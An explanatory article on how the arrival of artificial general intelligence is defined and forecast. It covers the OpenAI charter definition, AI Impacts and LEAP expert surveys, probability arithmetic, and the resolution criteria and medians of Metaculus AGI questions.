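# Artificial general intelligence: how its arrival is forecast and how the public would learn of it

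## What is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish arrival dates ranging from the next few years to well into the next century. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and partly because they use one name for different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement to definitions. But they add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

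### The definition in OpenAI's charter

A common starting point is the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several words in this definition need a number or a rule before anyone could use it as a test.

"Most" could mean more than half of all jobs, of all tasks or of all wages, and these measures can give different answers. A system that did the office work of rich countries would pass a test based on wages long before it passed one based on jobs, because so many of the world's workers earn little and work with their hands. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, faced the same difficulty in defining a related term. He accepted either a majority of full-time jobs or more than half of world wages, and tied both to the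 tasks that made up those jobs in 2016. Fixing the year keeps the target from receding as AI improves. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and a task that costs almost nothing no longer counts for much as "economically valuable". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the more basic objection that it is unclear what counts as economically useful work.

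"Outperform" could mean beating the typical employee or the best specialist alive. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a milestone that requires an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than matching the average office worker. OpenAI's wording also leaves out cost. A system that drafts contracts better than a lawyer but costs three times as much might outperform the lawyer and still change very little.

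OpenAI does not specify how long a system must run without human help, or how rarely it may ask for help, to count as "highly autonomous". A model might write a good market report, but only if someone supplies the brief, checks the figures and restarts it when it goes wrong. The model would have done much of the work, but it would still have needed a person to finish the job. The charter also does not limit the work to what people do at a computer, so on a strict reading it includes nursing and plumbing, although many people who use the term AGI have only computer work in mind.

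OpenAI's wording has also varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits any mention of work or autonomy. In April 2026, chief executive Sam Altman published new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Neighbouring targets, and which are harder

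Forecasters often predict the arrival of something more specific than AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. It also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could meet the same standard in every occupation. Karnofsky uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

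The automated coder is the easiest of these, since it covers one kind of work, all of it done on computers. HLMI is harder than AGI in the charter's sense because "every" replaces "most". Under the charter a system can fail at a long list of awkward tasks and still qualify, whereas under HLMI the last awkward task sets the date, and the machine must also be cheaper. Full automation of labour ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI, because occupations are, as 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, just bundles of tasks. (Survey respondents nonetheless put it decades later.)

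Transformative AI does not sit on the same ladder, because Karnofsky defined it by its consequences. He meant it to be mostly less restrictive than AGI. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enough to qualify while lacking many ordinary human abilities. So the demand on ability is lower, but something enormous has to follow from it. Karnofsky saw that his short definition left a great deal to judgement and wrote a longer one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

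- by being capable of all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- by being capable of the tasks behind most jobs or most wages, at a cost near that of employing people;
- by itself being the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A forecast of transformative AI predicts when AI will gain a particular ability if it uses the second route, but when a historical upheaval will occur if it uses the short definition. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Karnofsky worked, later acknowledged that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like the common talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

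### In the laboratory, in use, in the economy

Even with one definition of AGI, its arrival can refer to any of three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. A capability exists when a system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when people use it in common products and ways of working. Societal effects begin when it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

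A hypothetical forecaster, Ana, uses the charter definition throughout. She expects a company to have such a system in its laboratory in 2030. She thinks testing, safety rules and running costs will keep it out of wide use until 2034. She expects firms to then need years to reorganise their work around it, so she sees no clear effect on national productivity and employment figures before 2045. A journalist could quote Ana as saying 2030, 2034 or 2045, and she would not have contradicted herself. Forecasts from different professions can differ for the same reason. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability, while economists usually forecast its effects. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right.

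The length of these gaps is disputed. After American factories adopted electricity, manufacturing productivity took another two to four decades to respond, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and suggest that very capable AI might also help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is evidence only about the middle stage, though. Opening an account is much quicker than rebuilding a firm around a new tool, so rapid adoption is weak evidence for rapid economic effects. LSE's *Will AI replace coders?* criticises this kind of inference, from what a model can do to what will happen to work.

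### A forecast is a set of probabilities

Ana's "2030" is shorthand as well. Nobody knows the year, so a proper forecast gives a probability for each date. The table shows her forecast, with invented numbers. Each figure is the chance that the event has happened by the end of that year, so the figures never fall from one year to the next.

| By the end of | AGI exists in a laboratory | AGI is in wide use | Effects show in the economy |
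|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | under 1% |
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 2034 | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| 2045 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 2080 | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| Never | 6% | 9% | 15% |

The median date is the year in which a column reaches 50%, when Ana thinks AGI is as likely to have arrived as not. Her median is 2030 for the laboratory, 2034 for wide use and 2045 for the economy. For the laboratory, her 10% date is 2027, three years before the median, and her 90% date is 2080, fifty years after it. Forecasters call this stretched late end a long tail. It appears because progress can be only so much faster than expected but can stall for any length of time.

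In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

The date quoted from a forecast can matter more than who made the forecast. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both dates come from the same curve, but quoting only the first makes the forecast sound more urgent.

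Forecasters quote medians and rarely averages because AGI might never arrive. If a forecaster gives any probability to that outcome, the average of their possible dates has no finite value. The median is still a date as long as that probability is below 50%.

A long tail can also make a forecaster's median move much later simply because time passes. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. Ana must remove the half of her probability that lay on the years to 2030 and scale up the rest to total 100%. Her new median is the date at which the old column reached 75%, which is about 2041 if one draws a straight line between the rows for 2034 and 2045. Her median has moved eleven years later, though she has not changed her mind about the relative likelihood of the remaining years. Dates that move later are therefore not proof, on their own, that a forecaster reasoned badly.

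Many published forecasts also carry a condition. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event on the assumption that something else holds, for instance that no government slows AI development down. Ana might give 60% to AGI by 2030 if there is no slowdown and 20% if there is one, and think the odds of a slowdown are one in four. Her overall figure weights the two cases:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

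Quoting a forecast without its condition can make the forecaster sound more confident than they are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that they had been unclear about the conditions on their forecasts and that some of them had been making opposite assumptions. They now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how much governments will intervene. Under that assumption, Brendan Halstead gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His median therefore falls before 2030, but the actual date would be later if regulation slowed development.

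### What forecasters can measure today

Nobody can directly measure how far away AGI is, so forecasters use quantities they can count. Most of these concern models. A model is the program at the core of an AI system, and its developer trains it by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does better on large amounts of data. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and which models qualify can change within weeks. Sarma and colleagues report that four companies released new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each briefly took top positions in published comparisons before the next overtook it.

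Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Forecasters like compute because it depends on chips, electricity and money, which people already know how to project. But it is a crude measure of ability, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Companies also often keep their compute figures private.

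Benchmarks come closer to measuring ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which researchers score one model after another. Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell which of them is better. According to Sarma and colleagues, this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could hold down a job, since that involves a good deal that no fixed list of questions contains.

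### Existence, announcement, acceptance

This gap between scores and AGI itself matters most when someone declares that AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, test or threshold.

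AGI now has an announcement date, but that may differ from the date on which AGI exists. A company may keep a system private for months before announcing it, or may claim too much for one it has already released. The date on which other people accept that AGI has arrived may also differ, because it depends on what they regard as sufficient. In November 2026 Elon Musk declared that even superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had arrived, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of its model Claude. *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (NDTV, 2026) reported the reply of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that AI still cannot drive as well as a teenager with twenty hours of practice. Musk and LeCun were judging AI by different tasks,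 and even a verified proof would not settle which tasks should count.

People may also accept that a system was AGI only years after it was built. Brockman suggested that people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. If a consensus forms in 2033 that a system built in 2029 was already AGI, then Ana's forecast of 2030 was a year too late for when AGI first existed, but three years too early for when it was accepted.

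## What do surveys of experts say?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The year by which their combined forecast gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving has moved earlier with each survey, and is now 2042. But researchers in the latest survey who answered a question about occupations instead of tasks gave a combined date of 2098. Both years are hard to interpret without knowing who answers the surveys, how the questions are worded, and how AI Impacts combines thousands of responses into one date.

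### Whom AI Impacts asks, and what

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who has published at certain leading venues for AI research, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, describes the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 and sends reminders to people who don't answer the first message.

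Each respondent sees only some of the questions. AI Impacts assigns the different versions at random, so the groups who answer them should otherwise be alike.

Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the forecasts are conditional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this definition a very high bar and points out that "every task" includes physical as well as intellectual work.

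An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), set an easier standard for HLMI than AI Impacts' first survey did. It counted a machine as HLMI if it could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Its 170 respondents gave a median 50% date of 2040, compared with 2061 in the AI Impacts survey. Because the definitions differ, the later date does not show that experts became more cautious in the few years between the surveys.

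### From questionnaires to a single year

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways. Some respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve like Ana's.

AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's answers using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today, rise, and can have a long tail. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points, and AI Impacts uses the one that comes closest. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so even a researcher who suspects that HLMI will never arrive gets a curve on which it does, perhaps centuries from now.

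To combine the curves, AI Impacts averages them year by year. The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Three invented researchers show how it works:

| Researcher | Own 50% date | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 80% | 90% |
| B | 2045 | 50% | 62% |
| C | 2150 | 5% | 7% |
| Average of the three | 2077 | 45% | 53% |

The averaged curve passes 50% in about 2051. B, the researcher in the middle, said 2045, and the plain average of the three dates is 2077. All three years are fair summaries of the same opinions, but they measure different things. The choice made even more difference in Müller and Bostrom's data, where the median of the 50% dates was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because a few respondents named very distant years. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the AI Impacts data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*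 and stresses that fitting the curves and combining them both depend on judgement calls.

The curve fitting matters most for late dates. If someone in the fixed-years group gives a 30% chance for the last year on the form, their answers don't show when they think the chance will reach 50%, so AI Impacts takes that date from the fitted gamma curve. A combined date a century away therefore partly reflects AI Impacts' choice of curve.

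### The dates so far

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported them as 45 and 122 years from the time of the survey. The 2024 figures did not appear until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports them in some detail.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, full automation of labour | Gap in years |
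|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do.)

In 2016 researchers expected to wait 45 years for HLMI, and at the end of 2024 they expected to wait 18. Eight years had passed in between, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier. Thirteen of those 19 years came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved to 2047. AI Impacts calls this period, in which ChatGPT came out, "an eventful fourteen months". AI Impacts also went from two venues to six in that period, so some of the shift could come from asking different people. The later move from 2047 to 2042 is smaller but easier to interpret, since AI Impacts drew on the same six venues both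 times.

The latest results took 21 months to appear, so 2047 remained the standard figure long after researchers had given an earlier one, 2042. Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 in early 2026 as the result of the most recent large survey. The researchers who gave the 2042 figure had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026, and the earlier surveys suggest that researchers revise their dates when the technology surprises them. A survey today might well produce an earlier year, though the old answers don't show how much earlier.

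### Every task, or every occupation

The last column of the table contains the strangest result in the series. In 2023, researchers put full automation 69 years after HLMI, although the two dates should be close together because occupations are bundles of tasks.

The gap between HLMI and full automation appears even at the early end of the curves. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 results, the forecast chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027, but the chance of full automation did not reach 10% until 2037. The gap therefore cannot come only from how gamma curves extrapolate to the distant future.

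According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and another 774 estimated when full automation would. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI, and the difference between their forecasts must come from the questions.

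Sarma and colleagues explain it by treating full automation as a later stage that requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation would fit a question about when machines will actually hold all the jobs. But Grace and colleagues asked when occupations would become "fully automatable", which is also a question about what machines could do. Customers who prefer human waiters, or laws against robot judges, should not affect the answer.

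Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to differences between the two sets of questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents who dated full automation first had to consider several particular occupations. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does all day may be slower to accept that machines will do all of it, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to pass over. If so, the later date might be better considered. But thinking about familiar jobs may also lead people to picture the workplace changing at its usual slow pace, and to forget that they were asked when machines could do the work.

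Mowshowitz takes the second view, concluding that respondents were not thinking very hard about what they were predicting. The two dates imply that machines will do everything better than people, including AI research, yet still be unable to do every job for two generations. His criticism seems mostly fair. Most respondents were filling in a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes, and someone who had worked out what HLMI involves would be unlikely to predict that automating the last occupations would take another 69 years.

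*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports similar evidence from a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do "almost all economically relevant tasks" by 2060. AI Impacts' respondents gave the same year in 2022 for machines that could do every task, a harder target that ought to have a later date. The comparison is loose because the surveys were three years apart and reached different people, but many respondents may read any such definition as "human-level AI" and date that.

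Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Grace replies that such sensitivity is common in surveys and that her team discovered it by testing for it. As she says, the team has kept every version of the questions and reports the differences openly. News reports nonetheless tend to give only the HLMI date, 2042, which is the earlier one. The survey gives no reason to prefer 2042 to 2098, so anyone who quotes 2042 as what researchers think is adding their own judgment.

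### Who replies

Critics of expert surveys also worry that the wrong experts answer them. Toby Walsh suggested in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that researchers who have chosen to work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it soon. Müller and Bostrom's results fit this suggestion. People at a conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040, while the other three groups they surveyed gave 2048 or 2050.

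AI Impacts avoids that problem by inviting everyone who published at its chosen venues, but nine out of ten did not reply in the latest round. Grace argues that this is normal for this type of survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, about as large as hers, got 4%. Her comparison shows that AI Impacts ran its survey competently, but the results, like those of similar surveys, could still be biased if the people who didn't reply hold different views from those who did.

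She has better evidence on whether people alarmed by AI are overrepresented. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the topic irritated them.

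Those checks concern the survey's questions about risk, though, and the dates could be biased even if the risk estimates are not. AI Impacts' findings suggest that the dates may be too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues where it finds researchers to survey. These staff work with the most capable models first, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

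### Can AI researchers forecast?

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might not forecast well, because their job is building AI. Someone may know exactly how a model learns but have no particular skill at judging what the whole field will achieve in twenty years, let alone at putting a probability on it. Grace largely accepts this. She sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and calls them rough estimates. She adds that the answers vary so widely that individual respondents must on average be fairly inaccurate.

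She defends surveying experts by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides to regulate AI, or to leave it alone, is already relying on a guess about how the technology will develop. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather have the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the decision-maker's unstated ones.

This is a good reason to survey researchers, but a weaker reason to rely on the average year they predict. Averaging improves a forecast when people err in different directions and their mistakes cancel. But AI researchers read the same papers and try the same products. ChatGPT impressed many of them at once, and if they overreacted, or had been too cautious before, the average would contain the same mistake.

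Another approach is to survey researchers alongside skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has done this since 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the panel answers a new survey every month. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

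The Institute also surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who replied. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale where the top score, 10, means something comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases were small, though in the direction one would expect after nine months of rapid progress.

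### An 80% chance, and then a date

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI must be a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job;
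- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Compared with HLMI, this definition is looser in that it leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. It is stricter in that the system must match a very good professional and customers must be able to buy it, so an AGI that a company kept to itself would not count.

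The Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% probability, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting record rather than their expertise, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. This counts against the idea that experts' lack of forecasting training makes their dates too early or too late. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and this one may stay open for decades.

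It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is the halfway point only if the 80% event occurs. To find the overall chance by 2050, one has to multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The overall probability by 2050 is about 40%, so the overall median must be later. It falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so linear interpolation gives a median of about 2057.

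Combining the medians in this way is only an illustration, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Suppose three panellists give chances of 100%, 80% and 50% that the event will ever happen, and chances of 50%, 20% and 90% that it will happen by 2050 if it happens at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives overall chances of 50%, 16% and 45% that it will happen by 2050, with a median of 45%. An exact figure for LEAP would require each person's pair of answers.

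The 80% also needs careful reading because it is the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. An expert might be nearly certain that AGI will exist but expect colleagues to go on arguing about whether it does. The Institute has misreported the answers to a similar question. In 2025 it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, when experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events had matched the rapid scenario most closely. The Institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the difference, as a reader noted in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of a panel vote that could come years after the system exists.

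This may partly explain why LEAP's experts gave a later year (2050) than AI Impacts' respondents (2042) for a target that is easier in several ways. LEAP's experts answered more recently, which should, if anything, have made their date earlier. The two groups also contain different people, and no one has asked the same people both questions.

Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 and described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from a Romanian technology site, reports that 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The 22.3% is only 23 people,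 and the poll is far too small to compare with the thousands of replies to AI Impacts. But those 23 need not disagree with LEAP's experts about anything technical. One of them could think that today's best model is already AGI in Cybernews's sense and still give the Forecasting Research Institute a forecast of 2050, because the model cannot yet beat a very good accountant, lawyer and film editor at nine-tenths of what each of them does.

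## How do forecasting platforms and betting markets handle AGI?

Forecasting platforms keep a question open for years, let people revise their forecasts at any time, and score them when the answer is known. Betting markets pay out money instead of points. Surveys, by contrast, usually ask for an opinion once and don't score it. For both platforms and markets, someone has to write down in advance exactly what will count as AGI. The forecasts are about whether or when these conditions, called resolution criteria, will be met, so they are only indirectly about AGI.

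### How Metaculus produces and scores a date

The online platform Metaculus runs the two best-known questions about when AGI will arrive. Users answer by entering a probability for every possible date. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction" based on the median of these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones.

Suppose five users have median dates of 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2060. The middle one is 2031. If the last two users made their forecasts years ago and now count for a quarter as much as the others, the weighted median falls to 2029, although nobody has changed their mind. This weighting reduces the influence of abandoned forecasts, but it gives more influence to people who keep updating, who may be the people most excited by AI.

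Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that on a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave the right answer 100% scores zero and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity. Users found it odd that their scores could never be positive, so Metaculus converts them into a Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with chance, and a Peer score, which compares them with other forecasters.

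Users can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and enters 70% can expect an average log score of

0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3) = −0.61

If they enter 95% to look bold, the expected score drops to −0.93, because the occasional miss lowers the score so much. On questions about dates, the score depends on how much probability the forecaster put near the correct date.

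Metaculus' scores encourage careful forecasting on questions that resolve soon, such as an election next month. The general AI question, however, is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. It will close earlier if someone builds the system, but a user who thinks AGI is forty years away expects to wait forty years to find out whether careful forecasting improved their score. The scores are therefore a much weaker incentive on AGI than on the short-term questions that gave the platform its reputation.

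### What the two questions require

The Metaculus user Anthony wrote the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An earlier version of the page was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and any system that met its four criteria counted as an AGI. Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general" and uses a second, harder question for the "first general AI system". Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces its rules in full.

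| | "Weakly general" system | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande | Averages at least 90% across all subjects in a question-answering dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
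| Mathematics or programming | Matches the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark with its first answer |
| Action | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
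| Human comparison | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some people could do each part |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. "Adversarial" means the judges know how to look for a machine and do their best to expose it.

Both questions also require a single "unified" system, so a chess program linked to a chatbot would not qualify. The system has to be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the car.

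Metaculus has made the harder question slightly easier since it opened. The older version, which appears on Manifold, requires an average of 90% on the question-answering dataset and at least 75% in every subject. By March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the 90% average was required on that dataset. A model that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would fail the old requirement and meet the new one, so forecasts made before and after the change are about slightly different events.

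### Which criteria are still in the way

Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026, so it had not yet determined that any single system met all the criteria for either one.

The language and mathematics criteria in the weak question now look dated. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where one needs common sense to see what "it" refers to. Such sentences and school mathematics are easy for models that mathematicians use in research. The SAT criterion is hard to verify because it allows only ten exams in the training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which is full of old exams, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so a strict judge could reject even a perfect score.

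The remaining requirements are conversation and the Atari game. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. A bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* instead cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system as reasons for betting "no".

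The bettor's reason now looks stronger. AI companies keep improving their models' conversation because customers want it, but no customer is asking for a chatbot that can learn a 1984 video game in under 100 hours. The question could stay open only because the companies able to meet this criterion see no point in trying, and the question would then be a poor measure of AI progress.

On the harder question, models have most clearly passed the knowledge criterion. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 averaged above 90% on the Hendrycks dataset. The programming criterion should be within reach too, but developers now usually report results on newer benchmarks, which don't formally count. The two-hour Turing test is much more demanding than a short chat because an expert judge has time to test the system's memory, voice and hearing and to catch it contradicting itself.

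The model car requirement is probably why the question is still open. It is the only one of the four criteria that needs a robot, one that can pick up small parts and fit them together without breaking them. An AI could do every office job and still fail this requirement. The forecast date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, and it could be years too late for anyone who wants to know when AI will be able to do intellectual work.

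Metaculus could still resolve the question even if no system has been shown assembling the model Ferrari. It accepts a full demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen. General claims that AGI has arrived, like Huang's and Brockman's in September 2026, don't qualify as the developers' statement because neither man said that a system could pass these tests.

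### Only a public system counts

Both questions ask when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. The official date is the day its developers, or anyone else, first describe the system and its abilities in a public talk, paper or press release. If a company builds a qualifying system in 2028 and keeps it secret until 2031, the answer is 2031. If nobody outside the company ever hears of it, the question stays open, so even a perfect Metaculus forecast would give no direct warning of a secret AGI.

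Metaculus can also record a date in the past. If experts decided in 2028 that a system first described in September 2026 had met the criteria, Metaculus would record September 2026. This may explain why the October 2026 forecast for the weak question gave a 25% chance to dates up to 23 September, more than a month before the copy was made. Some forecasters may have thought that a suitable system was already public and only needed a test or a ruling. Others may not have updated their forecasts, and the published figures don't separate the two groups.

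### How the dates have moved

According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 still put the first general AI system about fifty years away. On 9 August 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. The table combines that figure with the 31 August median for the question on weakly general AI and medians from later copies of the same pages.

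| Date of copy | Median, weakly general system | Median, first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | not in the copy | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the weak date moved 16 months later, so the forecast wait grew by five months. Over the next three months or so, the weak date moved almost a year earlier and the general date about two years earlier. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra during those months is the most obvious explanation, but a change in the median doesn't show why people changed their forecasts.

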